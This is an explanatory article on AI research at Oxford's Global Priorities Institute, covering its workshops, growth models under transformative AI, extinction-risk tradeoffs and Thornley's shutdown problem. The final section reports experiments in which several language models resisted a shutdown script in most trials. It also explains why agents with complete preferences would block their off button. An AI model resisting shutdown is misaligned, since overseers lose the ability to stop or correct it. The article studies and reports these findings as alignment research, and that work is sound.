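# AI research at the Global Priorities Institute's workshops and events

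## The institute and the place of AI in its events, 2018 to 2026

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 to July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and, later, psychologists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, a field they called global priorities research. The institute had close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to decide where their money and careers will help most. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, serving from 2017 to 2022 according to her IAI speaker profile, *Hilary Greaves*. The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director when Vivalt left.

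The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) usually held two Oxford workshops a year, a large one in June and a smaller one in December. Most people came by invitation. According to its *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, GPI sometimes took applications too, and it favoured senior researchers, especially at the smaller workshops, because the field had so many junior ones. GPI's *History of GPI* counts 20 academic workshops in all. The numbered Oxford series accounts for 14 of them. GPI also held two memorial lecture series, for Derek Parfit in philosophy and Tony Atkinson in economics.

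For most of its life the institute's main subject was longtermism, the view that the effects of actions on the very long-run future mainly determine which are best. This view is motivated by the idea that the future could hold vastly more sentient life than the present. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek use the term more narrowly in their paper on growth, to mean AI that ends stable growth or a stable labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers).

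### AI in the workshop programmes

The Global Priorities Institute's first workshop, the *GPI workshop on longtermism* (2019), had sixteen talks on subjects such as discounting, extinction and long-range prediction, but none on AI. The institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019), held that July, had two. Olle Häggström questioned a leading theory of AI motivation, and Lewis Ho modelled when to begin AI safety research. Maximilian Negele also argued there that the field needed more philosophy of mind, since future machines might matter morally. GPI added this topic to its main agenda about five years later.

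After that, the workshops included very little on AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *3rd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019) had a whole day on predicting and influencing the far future, but no talk on AI. GPI's programmes for the 6th, 7th and 8th Oxford Workshops, held online in March, June and December 2021, list no talk mainly about AI, although all three omit the third day. In June 2021 Kian Mintz-Woo, who proposed adding long-term costs to the prices of goods, mentioned AI safety in passing as an area where his scheme might not work.

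The Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2022) included three AI talks, and the 12th (2023) included six.

| Workshop | AI talks | All listed talks | Days listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, March 2019 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 2 |
| 2nd, July 2019 | 2 | 30 | 2 of 2 |
| 3rd, December 2019 | 0 | 22 | 2 of 2 |
| 6th, March 2021 | 0 | 9 | 2 of 3 |
| 7th, June 2021 | 0 | 23 | 2 of 3 |
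| 8th, December 2021 | 0 | 24 | 2 of 3 |
| 11th, December 2022 | 3 | 15 | 2 of 2 |
| 12th, June 2023 | 6 | 38 | 2 of 2 |

A talk counts as an AI talk here if AI is its main subject or one of its two main subjects. The totals include keynotes but exclude welcomes, panels, speed talks, interviews and one cancelled talk. The workshops up to 2021 had 2 AI talks out of 124, and the two later workshops had 9 out of 53.

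Four more talks are borderline and would count under a looser rule. Two are Negele's talk and Teruji Thomas's December 2021 talk on whether we live in a computer simulation, which GPI later filed under digital minds (AI systems or other computer-based beings that might be conscious or have their own interests). The others are William D'Alessandro's 2022 talk on extinction risk in the distant future and Bob Fischer's 2023 talk on comparing welfare across species and, perhaps one day, between animals and machines. Including all four would make the figures 4 of 124 and 11 of 53, so the jump doesn't depend on which rule is used.

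Its date is less certain. GPI cancelled the 4th workshop, and there is no usable programme for the 5th or for the 9th, in March 2022. For the 10th, in June 2022, GPI listed only the first day, which had five talks, none of them on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than a week before the December workshop opened, so the speakers had very probably chosen their subjects before the public excitement began. There is almost no record after June 2023. GPI's listing for the 13th workshop (2023) covers one morning, PhilEvents' *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2024) is only a call for applications, and the 15th has no usable programme. The gap covers the institute's last two years, when most of its AI papers came out.

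Eight people from outside GPI gave the nine AI talks at its 2022 and 2023 workshops. None of them is marked as GPI staff or an affiliate on the institute's final publication list. Three of the six AI talks in 2023 were part of a single symposium hosted by New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program.

### Minds, markets and machines: the arguments

Four of the nine talks concerned whether AI systems could be sentient, and what would follow if they were. In the first, in December 2022, Jonathan Birch described a problem with testing AI systems for sentience. Researchers test animals by looking for markers, such as an animal tending its own wound, that sentience explains better than the alternatives do. With a system trained on huge amounts of human writing, there is always another explanation, because the writing is full of people describing their feelings and the system can reproduce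 whatever tends to persuade a reader. Birch called this the gaming problem. He thought the marker method was more promising for "low intelligence" artificial agents, such as emulations of animal brains.

Robert Long, speaking six months later, accepted that nobody may ever know for sure whether AI systems are sentient and proposed estimating the probability instead. He first estimates how likely it is that a given capacity is necessary or sufficient for sentience, then how likely it is that current or near-future AI systems have that capacity. Long held that the resulting chance of sentience is negligible only if the estimates are surprisingly conservative.

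An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose someone gives 20 per cent to the claim that a certain set of capacities suffices for sentience, and 10 per cent to the claim that a near-future system will have that set. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the system is sentient is at least 2 per cent, which few people would call negligible in a matter of this kind. But a sceptic can use the same arithmetic to reach a much lower figure. If sentience requires twelve separate capacities, and the system has an independent 50 per cent chance of having each, the chance that it has all twelve is about one in four thousand. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many necessary conditions one accepts and how closely they are correlated. Birch's problem also arises in judging whether a system has a given capacity, wherever the evidence comes from what the system writes.

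Jeff Sebo argued that a being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient or otherwise significant merits moral and legal consideration for its own sake, and that insects and AI systems merit it because they have such a chance. If Long's estimate is correct, AI systems meet that condition. Sebo's general principle is harder to assess, because it doesn't specify a threshold for "non-negligible" or how much consideration a small chance would warrant. He left open whether the law should extend its current idea of personhood to these beings or create a new kind of standing for them. Becca Franks, drawing on animal welfare science, asked about the consequences of error in each direction, since people may overestimate the needs of a system that merely seems sentient or ignore those of one that is. She wanted welfare standards for AI to draw on many disciplines and avoid taking humans as the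 model.

Vincent Conitzer, who spoke at both workshops, treated AI agents as players in a game. He worried that systems pursuing their own objectives will reach the same bad outcomes that game theorists have studied in people. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Conitzer argued that designers tend to model AI agents on people and so overlook solutions that are unavailable to people.

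In a well-known example from game theory, two programs read each other's code before they act, and each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Two copies of the same program will therefore cooperate. If a programmer secretly rewrites one of them to defect, the code no longer matches, so the other defects too and the programmer gains nothing. This works only if the programs have honest access to each other's code and match exactly, but human players could not do it at all. Conitzer thinks many of our intuitions about games, decisions and even belief stop being reliable for such agents. In his 2023 talk, he turned this into a research programme for the game theory of highly advanced AI. Cooperation between AI agents is arguably good only if it also serves the people they act for, since pricing programs that learn to keep prices high are cooperating too.

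The remaining three talks came from economics. Richard von Maydell modelled how AI affects competition between firms and the division of income. Maximilian Kasy argued that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective, while the people they affect have many different ones, so every system produces winners and losers and someone must weigh the gains against the losses. He therefore argued for democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. The early steps are persuasive, and they broaden the usual question about alignment, because a machine that does exactly what its owner wants may still be badly aligned with everybody else. They don't by themselves show that the weighing should be democratic. Kasy took that as a premise, which a defender of markets or of expert regulators would dispute.

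Wim Naudé reached the least expected conclusion of the nine, that humanity should speed up AI development as a precaution. Among the dangers he considered was an AI built by an extraterrestrial civilisation in a "Dark Forest" universe, where civilisations hide because any that reveals itself may be destroyed. His reasoning is presumably that a technologically backward humanity would have no defence against such a threat. He also recommended keeping up economic growth until humanity can build artificial general intelligence and expand into the galaxy, and doing more to search for extraterrestrial intelligence. But faster development also raises whatever risk our own AI poses, so the argument works only if the danger from outside is greater or more sensitive to delay, and nobody has good evidence about that danger.

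The June 2023 workshop closed with Bales of GPI and Charlotte Siegmann of MIT interviewing Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The announcement did not mention AI and gave the subject as which pressing questions academics could help to answer.

### The memorial lectures

The Atkinson lectures for 2024 and 2025 were also about AI. GPI and Oxford's economists founded the series in 2018 to interest academic economists in global prioritisation, according to the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025). Daron Acemoglu gave the 2024 lecture on 16 May, and its title is recorded in MIT's *Reclaiming Humanity in the Age of AI* (2024).

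Jeffrey Ely, a game theorist at Northwestern University, gave the second on 18 June 2025, six weeks before the institute closed. According to his abstract in OxTalks' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025), Ely asked whether market competition can keep AI under control. Profit-maximising firms use AI to automate production, and part of what they produce is more AI, which creates a loop in which something like natural selection can work. A machine programmed to tilt production towards making more machines will spread, and may displace machines that produce efficiently.

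Ely found that competition stops this, by making firms lose money on wasteful machines, only if AI systems are perfectly transparent. Without perfect transparency, self-promoting machines destabilise every efficient allocation, and the only stable competitive equilibrium pushes consumption down to catastrophic levels. This is an unusual model of losing control of AI because no machine has to deceive anyone or seize anything. Firms keep buying what looks profitable while less and less of the economy's output goes to people. However, the result is a theorem about a model, and perfect transparency is such a strict condition that it would be useful to know how quickly things go wrong when firms can see most of what their machines do.

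Orri Stefánsson's 2021 Parfit lecture was about whether equality of welfare should be a global priority, according to OxTalks. One title is not enough to tell whether AI ever came up in the Parfit lectures, the philosophy series.

### What changed in the research agendas

In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, dated February 2019, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) divided the institute's planned work into longtermism and general problems of prioritisation, and no heading in either part names AI. They did ask whether longtermism makes reducing existential risk the highest priority, and whether a useful notion of existential risk could cover more than extinction. They put animal welfare in an appendix of subjects for later. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) revised the agenda under the same title and kept philosophy and economics in one document.

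The change came with the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, which calls AI "a new focus area for us". The paper is undated, but it cites a preprint from July 2023, so it was finished after the June workshop. It also cites Conitzer's work on cooperative AI as an example of the modelling the institute wanted.

The paper sets out three areas. One is catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a loss of human control that leaves the future much worse, or a dictatorship that AI makes unusually repressive and long-lived. GPI asked for threat models, careful accounts of how a danger might arise and how large it is, and was equally interested in arguments for and against taking these dangers seriously. David Thorstad's critiques were the institute's main sceptical work on them. GPI also wanted research on reducing the risk, such as Elliott Thornley's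 proposal for agents that won't resist being shut down.

A second area is how civilisation develops if no catastrophe happens. The central idea is lock-in, where some feature of society persists for an extremely long time. For example, designers might give powerful AI systems a mistaken theory of what makes a life go well. Later generations correct ordinary mistakes, but they might not correct this one, and even a small error would then add up over a very long future. The paper also leaves open whether to pause AI development, continue it with more attention to safety, or accelerate it. The programme therefore covered Naudé's conclusion without endorsing it.

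The third topic is digital minds. GPI asked how to treat a system whose moral status is uncertain, and how a democracy could include beings that can copy themselves. If each copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins the election. GPI also saw a conflict inside its own programme, because a method that keeps AI systems safe for people might harm those systems or infringe their rights.

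The paper also noted that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify attention to the largest AI risks. It described the AI work as complementary to the work on longtermism but not reliant on it.

In November 2024 the institute replaced the joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. According to the institute's announcement, the *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has four sections: the long-term future, mind and wellbeing (including animals and digital minds), the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and broad questions of prioritisation. AI, which had no heading in the joint agenda, now had its own section and part of another, and animals had moved out of the appendix. The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) opens with more familiar topics: strategic problems in altruistic decisions, forecasting, and evidence about cost-effectiveness.

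### What the institute published

The final publication list in the Global Priorities Institute's history of itself covers work by staff and affiliates, wherever they published it, and papers that outsiders wrote for the working paper series. Of the 101 philosophy entries, 13 are under risks from AI and 9 under digital minds, together a little over a fifth. Another 40 are under future generations, longtermism and existential risk in general, and 27 are under decision theory and related topics. In economics, 5 of the 43 entries concern AI, but the true share is probably lower because the headings for animal welfare and effective giving have no entries under them. Psychology has the largest share, with 8 of 19 entries. If each paper is counted once, AI and digital minds account for 34 of 161 papers, about a fifth.

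Nearly all of the institute's AI research is recent. None of the 22 philosophy entries on AI is dated before 2023. Publication lags behind writing, though, and GPI's AI agenda cites a 2022 version of Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis and a 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's paper on growth. Even so, AI was a minority interest that grew quickly in the institute's last three years.

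Some workshop speakers and GPI researchers wrote together about digital minds. Birch, Long and Sebo, who had all spoken at the workshops, wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) with Patrick Butlin of GPI and six others. It was neither a GPI event paper nor part of the institute's working paper series. Butlin also wrote with Theodoros Lappas on principles for responsible research into AI consciousness, and Bales argued against creating AI systems that would serve us willingly. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad listed ten challenges in reconciling AI alignment with the ethical treatment of AI, a conflict that the AI agenda had already raised. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist at the institute, studied how reluctant people are to harm AI and how society might respond to AI that seems sentient. With Saad, he also studied expert forecasts of how fast digital minds might multiply.

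### Closure, and a workshop afterwards

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason, but says that interested researchers will carry on many threads of the work and points them to the agendas for open questions.

The workshop series continued after the institute closed. PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2026) announced a meeting in Oxford on 23 and 24 June 2026. Its call for applications listed "the potential for transformative AI" and the ethical challenges likely to follow first, then how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and then how the long-term future bears on present decisions. The call mentions only philosophical questions, whereas GPI's own workshops had mixed philosophy with economics. The listing names only Oxford University as organiser, so it is unknown who convened the meeting. It gives 23 speakers by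 affiliation, including one from Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI sentience and welfare, but it has no talk titles, so it is also unknown how many of them spoke about AI.

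## Economic growth under transformative AI

For about two centuries, output per person in industrial economies has grown at a roughly constant long-run rate of about 2 per cent a year, and wages have made up a roughly constant share of national income. Nicholas Kaldor identified both regularities in 1957, and most growth theory since then has built on them. GPI's main paper on AI and the economy, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), reviews what could end these regularities, putting models from many economists into one framework. Trammell and Korinek warn against treating steady growth as a law of nature, because world growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution and could do so again.

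### From working paper to journal article

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek, began as GPI Working Paper 8-2020. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a new version in 2023 and a heavily revised one in September 2025. The *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026.

The first version's subtitle described it as a guide to a "vast range of possibilities", and it explained basic economic terms for technical readers from other fields. In 2023 Trammell and Korinek concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital copy and improve itself. The 2025 revision is shorter and distinguishes these two effects more clearly. They now hold that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. They also replaced their definition of transformative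 AI, which was based on Kaldor's regularities, and now use the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

No surviving GPI workshop programme lists a talk on the review. Trammell spoke at the July 2019 workshop, but GPI lists his talk as "Subsidizing Patience". If the review was presented at a GPI workshop, it was most likely at the *5th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, held online in December 2020, whose programme is missing. GPI posted the review on the EA Forum two months later.

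### Capital as a substitute for labour

The framework starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and software, and L is labour. A and B measure how productive technology makes each unit of capital and labour, respectively. ρ (rho), which is never above 1, measures how easily capital can replace labour. When ρ is negative, each input is of little use without the other. When it is positive, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at 1 they are interchangeable. At 0, economists use a different formula, Y = (AK)^α(BL)^(1−α), in which capital always earns the share α of income.

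Suppose AK and BL both start at 100, and capital then grows tenfold while everything else stays the same. If competition pays each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, the labour share is (BL)^ρ / [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ].

| ρ | Output | Labour share | Total pay of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 → 91 | 50% → 91% | 25 → 83 |
| 0.5 | 400 → 1,732 | 50% → 24% | 200 → 416 |
| 1 | 200 → 1,100 | 50% → 9% | 100 → 100 |

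In the top row, output can never pass 100, however much capital the economy accumulates, because labour is the bottleneck. Most estimates put today's economies in this case, with ρ at or below zero. Lasting growth therefore has to come from B, technology that makes workers more productive.

Once ρ is positive, the bottleneck disappears. Output approaches AK and grows at about the rate sA, where s is the fraction of output saved and invested. If A is also rising, the growth rate keeps rising too. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots whose number doubles in one year and triples in the next.

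This change could happen without a sudden breakthrough. In a model that Robin Hanson published in 2001, robots can do any human job from the start but cost too much to be worth building. As capital gets cheaper, they eventually undercut human workers. Hanson assumed that the cost of effective capital halves every two years, and in Trammell and Korinek's account of his results, growth jumps from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent when robots become cheaper than human workers. The 2025 revision adds that even if robots never improve, ordinary technological progress will keep raising wages until robots are worth building. The argument assumes that somebody could build machines able to do all work at some finite cost, but not that such machines are affordable today.

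Trammell and Korinek answer the common objection that land, energy and minerals will run short by noting that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and that this share isn't noticeably rising. In their model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share. With a capital share of 33 per cent, growth is 1.5 times the rate of progress. If automation raises the share to 95 per cent, it is 20 times. The fixed supply of land stops growth from accelerating for ever, but the economy still grows more than ten times as fast as before. The increase in growth would be smaller if resources became much harder to replace as the economy expanded, which Trammell and Korinek accept may happen eventually.

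### Why wages could go either way

The table also shows that a falling labour share needn't mean falling pay. At ρ = 0.5, workers' share of income halves but their total pay doubles, because they still contribute something that machines do slightly less well. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Immigrants whose skills differ from those of the existing population raise that population's total pay, though people in the jobs the immigrants do best may lose. If the skills are identical, wages are unchanged once investment has caught up.

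Wages could fall in at least two ways. First, if machines are perfect substitutes for people and both need a resource in fixed supply, such as land, each additional machine makes that resource scarcer, and wages can fall towards zero while output soars. Second, better robots may attract investment away from equipment that helps people work, making human workers less productive. In that case, wages rise only if the technology people work with improves fast enough to compensate.

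Total spending on horses and sailing boats has not drifted towards zero, even though engines took over most of what they did. Korinek suggests that people may likewise keep paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services. The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because total spending on horses can hold steady even if there are far fewer horses.

These wage results mostly assume competitive markets. Richard von Maydell dropped that assumption in his talk at GPI's December 2022 workshop. According to his abstract in the programme, AI enters production directly and also helps a firm recruit and coordinate, so the firm can manage more workers and capital. AI improves with use and lets firms charge higher markups. Firms must also pay a fixed cost for AI infrastructure, which may shut out less productive ones. A larger share of income could then go to profits even if machines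 were still poor substitutes for workers, so a falling labour share would not by itself show that the economy had crossed the line in the table. Von Maydell wanted laws that spread the gains widely and early warning of growing market dominance.

### Automating one task at a time

Real firms replace labour gradually. In a model begun by Joseph Zeira and developed by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, output requires many tasks, and machines can do a fraction b of them. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one hardly makes up for neglecting another.

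Automation in this model works like an improvement in labour rather than an increase in the productivity of capital. Each time the range of human tasks halves, twice as many people can work on each remaining task. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is steady and labour's share of income stays stable and positive. Rapid automation can therefore accompany ordinary growth, as it may have done over the past two centuries.

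It also explains how a few tasks that are hard to automate can limit output across the economy. In the extreme case, an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If machines do 90 per cent of them for free, the whole workforce can move to the other 10 per cent, and output can rise tenfold but no further. Automating 99 per cent raises the limit to a hundredfold, and the limit disappears only when machines do every task. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back output weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that the dangers may come sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

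People also keep inventing new tasks. Trammell and Korinek warn that extrapolating from lists of today's jobs may make full automation seem closer than it is. But they doubt that new tasks can protect human work forever, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched them all could do the new tasks too. Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a model of this kind to economic data and found that wages rise for a time, then fall as automation nears completion. The early rise is the safer prediction, since how low wages fall depends on details of the transition that nobody can yet measure.

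### AI that does research

So far technology has improved at a rate set from outside the model. If AI does the research, that rate depends on the economy itself. In a standard model, with A now standing for the general level of technology,

g = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

where g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help, and it is below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With human researchers and a positive β, lasting growth requires an ever larger population. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ/β is about one third.

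If AI does all the research but production still needs people, research effort grows with the stock of capital, capital grows with output, and output grows with technology. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β) for a fixed population. Growth accelerates without limit if λ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, which fits Bloom's estimate, the exponent is −2, so every doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter, and growth from automating research alone would gradually die out.

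If the exponent were +1 instead, each doubling of technology would double the growth rate. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take six months and the third three months, and technology would become infinite by the end of the second year. No real economy could do this, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

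When AI enters production as well, the condition for such an explosion is easier to meet:

ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α is again capital's exponent in production, and ξ (xi) is its exponent in research, which equals λ if AI can do all the research. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for feedback, since better technology raises output and some of that output becomes new capital, which raises output again. With ξ = 1, β = 3 and capital's present exponent of about one third, the left side is 1.5, so growth does not explode unless α rises above two thirds. On these numbers, machines that can build and run most of the physical economy matter more for explosive growth than machines that can only do science.

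However, Bloom's figure describes human researchers across the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software efficiency, and either would be enough if the technology needed nothing from other industries. Developers could also copy their best AI researcher many times, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. But experiments take time, and some have to be done in sequence. Useful data may also come only from real economic activity, which millions of virtual scientists could not speed up by thinking. David Thorstad's doubts about runaway self-improvement depend on much the same question of diminishing returns.

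Even if research eventually runs into diminishing returns, it could first bring a burst of progress. By the review's estimates, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If the burst produced machines that could also do physical work, it would lead directly to explosive growth.

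### The evidence so far

William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether an economy is approaching such a change, including a rising growth rate and a rising capital share. He found little sign of it in 2021, and Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 don't alter that conclusion. They also found no surge in the supply chains for robots and computers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that language models had so far brought only modest productivity gains.

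This counts against the idea that a growth explosion had already begun, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one is coming. The evaluation group METR found that the length of tasks AI systems could handle was doubling about every seven months, and in the task model, large advances in AI may add little to output while important weak links remain. If the explosion starts in research, national accounts would give almost no warning of it. The theory is therefore hard to refute with economic data, which is a weakness as well as a defence. Direct measurements of λ and β in automated research would be a better test.

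Trammell and Korinek also reply to more cautious forecasts, including work by Daron Acemoglu, GPI's 2024 Atkinson lecturer. They say that many such models include AI's effect on production but omit its effect on research. This criticism is fair for long-run forecasts, but it matters less over a few years because discoveries take time to reach factories and offices.

Most of the models in the review assume that everyone who wants a job has one, which limits what can be learned from them about the transition. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, instead follows displaced workers as they look for jobs in other occupations. It compares modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and barely changes unemployment.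 Korinek and Jones are closely associated with models of explosive growth, so the fact that they take this scenario seriously is good evidence that the theory leaves the timing largely open.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Faster growth might come with a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones worked out how much of this risk a society should accept. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, not in GPI's series. In his simplest model, people choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. When they switch it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

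Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. They should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
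|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, and a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking. With γ = 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. Jones's starting values put people at 6 units of wellbeing out of a possible 7, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. The result also depends on the annual risk: at 2 per cent a year, the stopping point falls to five, which is below today's ratio of six, so people should never switch the AI on.

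Jones found that this cautious result changes if AI also lengthens lives. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra goods do, so they can offset a risk of death much more effectively. For example, suppose AI halved the ordinary death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People who cared only about their own lives, and valued every future year equally, would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction in exchange, even with no increase in consumption. If they discounted future years at 1 per cent a year, the limit would be 25 per cent. Longtermists would object that this leaves out everyone who would have lived later. If those people count, extinction would destroy far more than doubling the present generation's lifespan would add.

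Jones treats the yearly risk as fixed, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let it depend on technology and on how much society spends on safety. In their GPI working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that faster progress across the board can lower the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies will give up more for safety. According to the OxTalks abstract for Trammell's May 2024 talk at Oxford's economics department, this holds unless running hazardous experiments side by side is sufficiently more dangerous than running them one after another. Wim Naudé also concluded in his workshop talk that faster progress can lower the total risk, but by a less conventional route.

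## The shutdown problem

Charles Jones's calculation of how much extinction risk to accept assumes that people can switch the AI off whenever they choose. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who worked at GPI and later at MIT, studies whether they could. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that did nothing until someone pressed the button would never interfere with it, so the hard part is making the agent useful as well.

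Thornley gave none of the eleven AI talks on GPI's workshop programmes from 2019 to June 2023. He published most of this work over the next two years, from which almost no programmes survive. His theorems appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) set out a training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, GPI Working Paper 16-2024, which a machine-learning journal published the following year. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), GPI Working Paper 5-2025, gives the fullest statement of the theory. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) presented tests on language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, after GPI had closed.

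### Why an agent would meddle with its button

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that the button is pressed, and the average outcome is worth 7. Blocking the button cuts that chance to 10 per cent and raises the average to 9.4, so the agent blocks it. If the two values were swapped, the agent would try to get the button pressed.

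The first theorem makes this general. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its six conditions, which in plain words are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks exactly equal makes no difference to it.
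- It predicts what it will do later and takes that into account now.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers its prospects with one.

An agent will leave the button alone, then, only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. But if the agent is exactly indifferent between carrying on and shutting down, one extra penny from carrying on breaks the tie. A useful agent must notice small differences in outcomes, so it will nearly always care whether its button is pressed.

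Thornley proved three theorems, which together suggest that such agents will often interfere even when doing so requires a sacrifice. The problem is worse with patient agents, which will sacrifice more to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one unit a day for as long as it runs. If it values each day half as much as the day before, its whole future is worth two units, and it would never give up more than that to avoid shutdown. If it values each day at 99 per cent of the day before, its future is worth a hundred units. Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

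Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out a person asking the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. A request can also work as a warning, since people who ask a machine to stop usually have a reason. And an agent that cares about human wishes would mind tampering with its shutdown button after such a request, which violates the last condition in the list. Thornley and colleagues argue that proposals of this kind work only if the agent already has the goal of serving its user, which seems to require solving the alignment problem first. Thorstad thinks an agent could fall well short of full alignment and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His point weakens the theorem as an argument for existential risk. It is less damaging to Thornley's engineering proposal, which is meant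 as a backstop in case an agent turns out not to care what people want.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews are inconclusive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the behaviour therefore looks like confusion about which instruction took priority, and it is weak evidence of how agents with long-term goals of their own would behave.

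### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Some proposed solutions keep the agent's preferences complete. One adds a correction to the agent's goals so that shutting down is always exactly as good as carrying on, but the agent then acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no reason to keep its off switch working. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest making shutdown the agent's goal and having it earn shutdown by doing useful work, but such an agent might misbehave on purpose so that people switch it off.

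In an online essay also called *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley instead looked for preferences that would keep an agent both shutdownable and useful. He first called the result the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, then renamed it after its main condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

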